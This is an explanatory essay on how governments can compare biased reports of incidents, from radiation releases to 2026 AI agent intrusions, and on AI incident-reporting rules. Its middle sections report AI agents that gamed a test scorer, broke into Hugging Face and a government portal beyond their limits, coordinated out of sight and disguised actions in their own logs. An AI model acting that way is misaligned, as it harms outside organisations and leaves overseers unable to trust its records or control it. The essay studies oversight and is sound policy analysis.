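The best argument for Russia's position is the lack of heavy contamination near the plant. A French group, CRIIRAD, took eight soil samples around Mayak, none closer than about 16 km, and only one contained unusual levels of ruthenium. Masson and colleagues concede that this is less contamination than they would expect after a major release. They suggest that the sampling may have missed the cloud's path and that scientists do not fully understand how ruthenium settles when it escapes as a gas. The claims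 about alarms and employees are harder to assess because they depend on records that Rosatom controls.

A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met in January and April 2018 without agreeing on a source. European regulators asked to take measurements on site, which might have settled the question, but *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, by the European nuclear regulators' group ENSREG, records that the request "did not receive a positive answer". ENSREG locates the source no more precisely than between the Volga and the Urals. Van Leuven and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no country had officially declared a release.

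Many of the observers had interests of their own. Several European governments were on bad terms with Moscow, and France, whose radiation institute co-led the 2019 study, has a reprocessing plant that had released ruthenium in the past. But laboratories in Belarus, a Russian ally, contributed measurements too, and the Russian weather service also detected the cloud. Bias is therefore a poor explanation for the finding that the cloud came from the east, though it could have affected how readily people accepted the theory about the cerium source.

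| Question | What measurements established | What depended on a government's word |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, Chernobyl | contamination in each country that measured it | deaths, the state of the reactor and how long the release would last |
| Origin, Chernobyl | a reactor accident, probably at one of five Soviet sites | which plant, until satellite images confirmed it days later |
| Responsibility, Chernobyl | very little | what the operators did and what was wrong with the design |
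| Severity, ruthenium | harmless levels in Europe and a rough size for the release | whether workers at the source were exposed |
| Origin, ruthenium | very probably the southern Urals, with Mayak the likeliest site | Mayak's own records |
| Responsibility, ruthenium | probably the reprocessing of used fuel | whether an accident happened and who caused it |

### Asking the country concerned

After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to give early notice of a nuclear accident if the release could affect radiation safety in another country. The country responsible for the 2017 release could have argued that the levels were too low to require notice. On 7 October, the IAEA asked 43 European member countries for their data and any known source. All of them sent data, but none declared an accident.

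The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more formal procedure for the same problem under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers health threats of any origin, including radioactive ones. Article 9 allows WHO to consider reports from sources other than the country concerned, such as other governments, laboratories or the press. WHO must assess these reports and, before acting on them, consult that country and try to obtain verification. It may keep a source confidential only when it has a good reason. Countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours if practicable, about evidence of certain health risks outside their own territory, such as contaminated goods they have imported.

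Under Article 10, WHO verifies a report by telling the country what it has heard and asking for confirmation. The country has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to provide the public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the event, which may include supporting an on-site investigation. If the country declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

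Amendments adopted in 2024 took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, but they did not change the main steps. Article 9 and the 24-hour deadlines are unchanged in the amended text published by the Council of the EU. WHO must now offer its help "upon receiving" information about a possible emergency, rather than "when" it receives it. Under a related change to Article 8, countries "should", rather than "may", keep WHO informed about events they are not obliged to report.

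The country concerned can't block action by refusing to answer, because WHO has to seek verification but doesn't have to obtain it before acting. The deadline also makes silence easier to notice. But the country hears the outside report before it replies, so it can choose to admit no more than others already know, as the Soviet government did in 1986. WHO can't inspect a site without the country's consent.

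On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China replied on 3 January, after the deadline, and confirmed 44 cases. Two days later, WHO told other countries that, according to the Chinese investigators, there was no evidence of significant transmission between people. Outside reports had revealed the outbreak, but WHO still depended on China to learn whether the disease was spreading between people, which mattered most to everyone else. China confirmed on 20 January that it was.

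## Who has seen and reported AI incidents

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, most of the evidence is in logs that belong to the agent's developer and the victim, so everyone else depends on what those two share. By contrast, any laboratory under a radioactive cloud can take its own sample. Several AI agents entered outside organisations' systems in 2026, and the reports that followed sometimes differed because their writers had different interests or different logs.

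### What each party can observe

A developer can read its agent's instructions, the commands the agent ran and often its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works through a problem. If the agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the developer knows much less about what happened inside them. The victim can see which files the intruder opened, but may not know who was running the intruder or why.

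The reasons in the last two columns of this table are inferences from each party's position, not motives that anyone has admitted.

| Observer | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see | Reasons to understate | Reasons to overstate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | the agent's instructions, actions and reasoning | the full damage to others | a shutdown order, lawsuits, lost customers | showing how capable its models are |
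| Cloud provider | accounts, payments, computing use, network traffic | what a customer is trying to do | losing a customer, blame for weak security | shifting blame to a customer |
| Victim | its own logs and the damage | who ran the agent, and why | embarrassment, liability | excusing weak defences, compensation |
| Outside evaluator | its own tests and the records a developer shares | records the developer leaves out | keeping access to developers | demand for its services |
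| Intelligence service | traffic on many networks, foreign communications | the agent's reasoning, a firm's internal decisions | protecting its sources | a larger budget, blaming a rival |

One party can have several of these motives at once. A developer may want the harm to look small and the model that caused it to look powerful. A victim may want customers to believe both that it lost little and that no ordinary defence would have stopped the attack. A government that assumes each observer is biased in only one direction, as the simplest models do, could therefore misread reports from both the developer and the victim.

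### The Hugging Face breach, report by report

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

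The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, so both guesses were wrong. Hugging Face could tell from its own logs what the intruder had done, but not who was running it.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse those logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A victim without that option might have had to report later or in less detail.

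OpenAI had much more evidence but had not connected it. Its August technical report describes two earlier alerts. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to agents in a test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

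The responders on 27 June had seen agents using the service as a message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. The cheap-talk models treat a developer as a single sender that has observed how severe the hazard is. At OpenAI, different employees knew different parts of what was happening, so the company could have sincerely said in early July that nothing serious was going on.

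On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, but the staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI found the connection on 20 July. The files that the agents had stored on an outside service included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar account based on a talk by OpenAI on 5 August, so both versions come from OpenAI.

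This cross-check was unusually strong because each company had found the same credentials in its own records, and neither could easily have invented details that matched the other's. Comparing the records showed where the attack had come from, and neither company had to trust the other's view of how serious it was.

### How OpenAI described its part

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models had been pursuing a narrow testing goal. It also encouraged other organisations to apply for access to its models for cyber defence. Judging from the text, OpenAI may have wanted to acknowledge the harm, limit the blame and show what its models could do.

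OpenAI also said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It explained in August that the alert concerned its own systems, and that it connected the alert to the attack on Hugging Face only after finding the credentials. Readers of the July statement could easily have thought that the team had detected the attack itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

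Another of OpenAI's statements was accurate but left out a fact relevant to judging Astra, its next model. On 28 July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, it added that a model from the same family as Astra had taken part in the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI stressed that this model was distinct from Astra and had different later training.

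Some changes in a company's account reflect what it has learned. OpenAI first referred to a "pre-release model" and later explained that it was a research prototype never intended for release. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that dated corrections are useful because they preserve what an organisation knew at each stage, and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently.

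### What the accounts agree on

Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July. Two more reports followed on 26 August, one from OpenAI and the other from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

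All three accounts date the end of the attack to 13 July, but they begin at different points. OpenAI's account begins on 8 July, when agents in the tests first reached the internet. Hugging Face's begins early on 9 July, with the first action the company could recover. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 July. The three start dates refer to different events, so they don't contradict one another.

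The figures for the size of the attack also measure different things. The company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), gives a count of about 17,600 actions and refers to "the agent" throughout. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Hundreds of agents sharing the same tools can look like one intruder to the victim.

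Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories belonging to Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the first might underestimate how much the agents took.

The August reports agree that OpenAI's internal prototype did most of the damage and that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly released model, contributed. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents involved to the prototype. They also agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks made the agents more likely to cheat. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22 per cent.

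### What the agents were trying to do

The accounts differ most about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, both companies said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers days before the attack, within hours of setting up the message board. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got those answers, though OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

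The agreement between the two companies in July only weakly confirmed their explanation, because Hugging Face cited OpenAI's announcement for the first stage of the attack and OpenAI said it had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face also presented its view of the agents' purpose as an inference.

Wijk and colleagues had better evidence on this question because they could search the agents' messages and chains of thought. The agents' motive matters for prevention. If they had wanted only the solutions, protecting the solutions better might have removed their reason to attack, but agents that already have the answers and want to deceive the scorer would still have one.

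Their conclusion is not certain either. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records they were reading. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

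### How independent the outside review was

The review was independent in some respects. OpenAI didn't pay for it, although it provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The reviewers reached their own conclusion about motive, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or try to verify it.

But OpenAI supplied both of the main sets of records, defined the period the reviewers could investigate, and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed questions also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Wijk and colleagues say their report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions.

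The reviewers also disclose an incentive of their own. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the reviewers didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings. It probably gave them a reason to soften criticism of OpenAI.

The reviewers tested whether OpenAI had given them enough records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The reviewers then took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents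 responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This comparison could reveal a gap in the transcripts, but not an event missing from both the transcripts and the message board.

The agents had also interfered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained actions that an agent had disguised. All the examples the reviewers found were small experiments. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents changed the message board, but OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to change it. Unlike a radioactive cloud, which can't alter the filters that record it, an AI agent may be able to alter its own logs.

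| Account | Main evidence | Other parties' part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | its own security logs | outside forensic specialists helped to investigate |
| OpenAI, 21 July | its own records | it had compared findings with Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, late July | its own logs, and agent logs recovered from an outside computer | OpenAI contributed |
| OpenAI, 26 August | its own records | CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked key findings, and the outside review informed its analysis |
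| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | messages and transcripts from OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates, commented on drafts and could redact |

These five accounts rest mainly on two bodies of evidence, one held by each company, so they are not five independent warnings. The outside review helped most with the agents' reasoning but could do little to check how OpenAI had responded. The earlier alerts became public through OpenAI's own report, which prompted Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

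### The Medicare portal

The Australian government did not notice when, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got past access restrictions on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the government was not notified until 10 September.

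OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover its agent's access to the Medicare portal, and nearly four more to tell anyone in the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company then sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, which is responsible for the site. The agency read it the next day but took another four days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service. It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts.

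OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a full account, but acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. That explanation is plausible, since its first statements on the Hugging Face breach needed correction. The company may also have feared legal action or more bad publicity, though this is an inference.

Australia, like the organisations in India that hadn't noticed agents in their systems, didn't know there was anything to disclose, so it could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence.

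Once the government knew of the access, it could check some of what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The government knew without OpenAI's help what the site held, and Defence minister Richard Marles said it held only aggregated statistics. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that a forensic investigation was under way with the Signals Directorate's support.

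The government's account was less clear for three other official websites. BOL News reports that officials said the agent's use of those sites was authorised and involved only public information. But The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Albanese said the agent might have affected them too, though this was unconfirmed. The statements may differ only because they were made at different stages of the investigation.

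In July, OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after finding the connection. It had taken nearly four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare access after discovering it. OpenAI may have reported the breach faster because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and held evidence pointing to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky. The breach was also much more serious, which could also explain the difference, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

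### Google, Meta and the same evaluator

Google has also acknowledged that one of its models went beyond the limits of a test. The Insider reports that Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during testing in May. According to the article, Google was at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The Google and Meta cases both involved Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. Dubach notes that OpenAI described other incidents, involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

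When two developers both admit that their AI models escaped from tests, their admissions are weaker evidence that models tend to escape if both used the same evaluator, because a single mistake in the evaluator's test environment could have caused both incidents. To tell whether the cause was the models or the mistake, a government would need to know what the test environments had in common and whether similar models escaped from tests run by someone else.

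An evaluator that works with several developers could be a valuable witness because it may notice a pattern that no single developer can see. But if its own set-up contributed to an incident, it has a reason to play down its share of the fault. It might prefer to blame the model, while the developer might prefer to blame the test environment. Both may want the incident to look minor, as with the developer and cloud provider who agreed about severity but disagreed about fault.

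The number of incidents a developer has admitted is also a poor guide to how many it has had. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it reviewed its old records. A company that never does this will have fewer incidents to report, even if its agents behave no better.

### Cloud providers and intelligence services

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion in its case, and OpenAI reported the one in the Medicare case. No cloud provider or intelligence service gave the first warning in either case.

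In the Hugging Face breach, the agents used an application that a customer had placed on Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). Modal had an obvious interest in distinguishing its platform from the customer's application.

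OpenAI and the outside reviewers also say that the agents did not compromise Modal's platform. OpenAI cites Modal's confirmation, and the reviewers worked mainly from OpenAI's records. The claim may well be true, but the three statements of it are not based on three separate inspections of Modal's systems.

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the application and used them to reconstruct what had happened. A cloud provider can sometimes preserve records like these, or notice unusual activity across many customers, even when it can't tell what an agent is trying to do.

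Public reports may understate what these observers notice. A cloud provider can warn a customer privately, and an intelligence service may keep quiet to protect its methods. In the Medicare case, Services Australia told the Signals Directorate about the access, and the directorate could then help investigate the government's own systems.

### Accusations between rivals

Schneier suggests that if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. Even if the technical evidence had been the same, a Chinese developer might have been less willing to contact the victim and compare credentials, and American officials might have been less willing to believe the attack was an accident.

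The same problem of trust arose in September 2026, when the United States accused Chinese firms of copying American AI models and China denied it. One way to copy a model's abilities is distillation, which means asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers.

An American developer can see which accounts sent the questions and may find signs that they were working together, but it can't see what the account holders did with the answers. The Chinese firm knows what it used for training, but outsiders usually can't inspect its records. Researchers can test whether two models give similar answers, but similarity alone doesn't prove copying, because both may have learned from the same public text.

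Both sides probably have strong incentives. American developers could gain from restrictions on their competitors, and the US government could use the accusation of copying in its wider rivalry with China. An American developer also has a reason to keep quiet about copying, since it might reveal weak control over its accounts. Chinese firms and their government have reason to deny copying to avoid penalties and protect the firms' reputations. These motives are inferred, and they don't show which side is right.

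When an American developer accuses a Chinese firm of copying its model and the firm denies it, an outside government can learn little from either statement if each side would have said the same thing whatever the truth. Statements against a party's interest would be more useful, such as a Chinese firm admitting that it used some answers from an American model, or an American developer clearing a particular Chinese competitor. The government would still need to find out whether the firm had copied anything and how much the copying had improved its model. The American developer's account records bear mainly on the first question, while answering the second would require the Chinese firm's training records and experiments.

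## Collecting and comparing warnings of an AI incident

A government must receive accounts of an AI incident before it can compare them. Several channels for such reports exist or are being developed. Most carry one party's account to one recipient, and the published rules don't specify who should compare it with other parties' accounts.

### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House describe the agreement similarly, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't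 define what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

The November meetings did not publicly settle these questions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue.

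Bessent's wording suggests that each government would report on its own country's models. The sender would then usually want a weaker response, because it would be trying to convince the other government that an escaped agent was not an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that it is unclear how either government could give that assurance. As with the Soviet announcement in 1986, admitting that the incident was grave would be more informative than claiming that it was minor. The receiving government could also check the message against its own logs, if its systems had detected the agent.

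A channel limited to each side's own models would not carry the warning in the opening case, where a rival's intelligence service reports on another country's developer. The channel's link to trade policy could also weaken it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first round took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. If the officials who negotiate over chips also handle warnings, either side might withhold one during a dispute.

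Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the two governments would each have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents before agreeing on which incidents to share with each other. He thought the work would probably require dedicated technical staff.

### What the American guidance counts as an incident

On 16 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on its task, or the controls that keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify even if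 it harms nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that almost became a control incident.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, or plants a hidden trigger in the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the incident, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

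This distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but it also makes the category depend on a cause that the parties may dispute. The developer described earlier wanted to blame a foreign saboteur for its agent's escape. If it reports that someone in the rival country tampered with the agent, it can argue that no control incident took place. Officials who compared only the reports filed as control incidents would miss the developer's account. They would do better to collect every report of an agent acting outside its limits and decide on the cause later.

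*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 proposal, avoids this problem by defining an incident differently. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would have to explain why it thinks the system doesn't endanger national security. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that argument, whoever caused it. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could demand the information it needed to investigate.

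Under the October guidance, most reporting remains voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies also ask developers to give affected outsiders a way to report to the developer. A developer may therefore be the first to hold both its own logs and the victim's account, although it has an interest in the result of comparing them.

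### Legal duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which several large developers have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also asks developers to look for incidents in outside sources, such as press reports and research papers, and to tell third parties how to report incidents.

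California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform a suitable authority. The Act defines critical safety incidents narrowly, so an intrusion that hurts nobody and does limited damage counts mainly if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

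New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a deadline of 72 hours.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | How soon | Comparison of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | either government | the other government | promptly, with no published deadline | no published procedure |
| US guidance of October 2026 | developers and evaluators, mostly voluntarily | NIST and NSA, and CISA where the law requires it | no single deadline | developers collect accounts from affected parties |
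| EU | developers of the most capable models | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | developers check outside sources, but the AI Office has no set procedure |
| California | developers, and the public if they wish | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | possible, but not required |
| New York, from 2027 | large developers | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | no set procedure |

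All three legal deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred, so they would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to discover its agent's access to the Medicare portal.

The AI rules also generally do not require a cloud provider to report the behaviour of an agent it hosts for someone else, though a government would particularly want that information. Cybersecurity law may require the provider to report an intrusion into its own systems. If the developer files in California, the victim reports to CISA and a foreign government uses the diplomatic channel, no single official may see all the reports.

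### Three reports on one incident

Suppose a government has solved that problem, and one official receives three sealed reports on the severity of an incident. The developer has a bias of −0.2 and reports 0.3. A cloud provider has a bias of −0.1 and reports 0.5. A rival country's intelligence service has a bias of 0.2 and reports 0.8.

Both firms want a weaker response than the government does, so the official can apply the higher-report rule, which gives 0.5. The gap between their reports is mildly reassuring, because firms that had agreed on a false figure would probably have sent matching reports.

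Without the provider's report, the official might split the difference between 0.3 and 0.8 and respond at 0.55, which would reward either side for lying. If the true severity is 0.8, the developer wants a response of 0.6. An honest report would have led to a response of 0.8, which is 0.2 above that target, but falsely reporting 0.3 leads to a response only 0.05 below it. If the true severity is 0.3, the service wants a response of 0.5, and exaggerating to 0.8 likewise reduces the gap between the response and its target from 0.2 to 0.05.

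The test for deterrent responses derived earlier rules out every response between the two reports. To deter the service, the response must be at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, and to deter the developer, at most 0.4 or at least 0.8. Only a response of at most 0.3 or at least 0.8 deters both. A compromise could deter both only if their reports were at least 0.8 apart, but they are only 0.5 apart.

A responsible official might still reject both extremes, because the test assumes one of the two parties is honest and the provider's figure suggests both may have slanted their reports. The table shows what each party would have done at four possible severities. A party that reports a severity beyond its target is exaggerating by more than its bias.

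| True severity | Developer's report of 0.3 | Provider's report of 0.5 | Service's report of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | honest | 0.2 too high, against its own interest | 0.3 beyond its target |
| 0.5 | exactly its target | honest | 0.1 beyond its target |
| 0.6 | 0.1 beyond its target | exactly its target | exactly its target |
| 0.8 | 0.3 beyond its target | 0.2 beyond its target | honest |

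A severity of 0.5 or 0.6 calls for a much less extreme response than 0.3 or 0.8. A response of 0.3 gives the developer exactly what it wants if the severity is 0.5, and a response of 0.8 does the same for the service if the severity is 0.6. In either case, a response meant to punish lying would fully reward one of the liars.

It would also increase the expected loss. If the official's best estimate is 0.55, moving the response to 0.3 or 0.8 adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to that loss, however uncertain the estimate is. This is three-quarters of the loss a government expects when it has no information at all. The developer has read its agent's logs, while the service has watched traffic on its own networks, so they could disagree this much without either lying, and the official may have nobody to punish. A response of 0.8 might mean shutting down services that hospitals and firms rely on, which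 would be hard to defend if the evidence pointed to 0.55.

These reasons apply to the official on duty, who is handling one incident. But the parties will remember the result, and if they expect a compromise next time, they will exaggerate further. The table's reasoning would then fail too, because it rests on the assumption that a party is unlikely to exaggerate far beyond its target.

The provider's report helps because it lets the official act on the middle of the three sealed figures, here 0.5, without making any extreme threats. Since all three figures differ, at least two must be wrong, and the middle one may be too. If all three parties habitually report their own targets, the actual severity is 0.6, which is 0.1 above the middle figure. An official who worries more about underreacting than overreacting could reasonably choose a response closer to 0.6.

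### Separate or open reports

The government can rely on the middle figure only if the two firms report without consulting each other, and some current practices encourage them to talk. The October guidance calls for developers to coordinate with affected parties. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification. Such terms could require a cloud provider to share its observations with the developer before reporting to the government.

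Forbidding contact between firms that observe the same incident would be a mistake. OpenAI and Hugging Face established where the July attack had come from by comparing stolen credentials, and a rule against such exchanges could leave an agent running for longer. The government could instead ask each firm to file a severity figure before discussing severity with the other, while letting them exchange technical details, such as credentials and server addresses, at any time. A long list of stolen credentials would still hint at a serious incident, but the firms would find it harder to settle on a common figure.

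The delay would be a few hours if firms had the form ready. The harm to cooperation could be greater. A firm that has to name a figure early will sometimes need to correct it, and if officials treat every correction as a lie, its lawyers will advise it to wait until the deadline. Officials could reduce this problem by recording each correction with its date and the new evidence behind it. They should also ask the provider for its figure quickly, since the guidance encourages developers to publish early.

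A government that uses everything it learns to decide on penalties could lose cooperation. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information from formal notification of an authority. Developers who share near-misses so that others can learn from them may stop if the same details lead to a shutdown order. Keeping the exchange separate from formal notifications protects it, but the official comparing severity reports may then lack useful evidence.

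### One round or two

A second round lets one of the opposed parties answer the other. The developer and the rival's intelligence service each have a bias of 0.2, so the expected loss is about 0.005 whichever speaks first. If the developer speaks last, the official can grade severe incidents better and doesn't have to show the service what the developer has admitted.

In the worked case, the official would show the developer the service's figure of 0.8. The developer could accept it or object, and if it objected, it could choose any response at least 0.4 lower. If the true severity was 0.6, the developer would object and get its target of 0.4. The service wanted a response of 0.8 but would have done better by reporting 0.6, because the developer would then have gained nothing by objecting.

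The official would have to be willing to respond at 0.4 or less, relying on what the firm whose agent caused the incident says. That is easier to defend than responding below every figure the official has received, but the public might still see it as favouritism. The service may also refuse to take part if the developer can work out from the service's figure what the service has been able to observe. Passing on only the number, without the evidence behind it, limits what the developer can learn but also makes it harder for the developer to explain an honest difference between the figures.

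A second round is more useful for requesting records than for asking the two firms to comment on each other's figures, which would achieve little because both want a mild response. If the provider reports that the agent used 40 accounts and the developer reports three, the official can ask the developer for its account logs. Examining the logs could take days, so the official would have to decide on a provisional response first.

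### A common form and a record of sources

Reports of 0.3 and 0.5 may not conflict if the parties use different scales. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set up its own severity scoring, and they leave incident severity scores for future work. Counts can also mislead. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, reports that agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs. One organisation might report these as ten incidents, another as 19 and a third as a single faulty test.

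The article proposes a short common record that countries could adopt without having the same AI laws. It would include:

- the agent's assignment and the tools it had
- what it did or tried to do beyond that assignment
- the evidence for classifying the event
- how the operator detected and contained it
- any effects on others
- the conditions under which the operator resumed testing or use

It would also separate observed behaviour from guesses about what the agent intended. This would have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face both gave a motive for the attack that outside reviewers later disputed.

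For cross-checking, the form would need a severity scale with examples at several points, so that 0.5 means the same thing to a cloud provider as to a developer. Agreeing on those examples would take months of negotiation, with each industry wanting its own typical accidents rated near the bottom. Eurasia Review acknowledges that small research teams may lack the staff and protected logs that detailed reporting requires. A first report with only the essential fields, followed by a fuller one, would reduce the burden and the delay.

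Each report should also state whose logs the sender examined, whose accounts it read before choosing its figure, and which parts it inferred. If the provider got its 0.5 from a briefing by the developer, the official doesn't have three independent observers, and the middle figure is much less useful. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how guidance on logs should cover provenance (where data came from) and forensic evidence.

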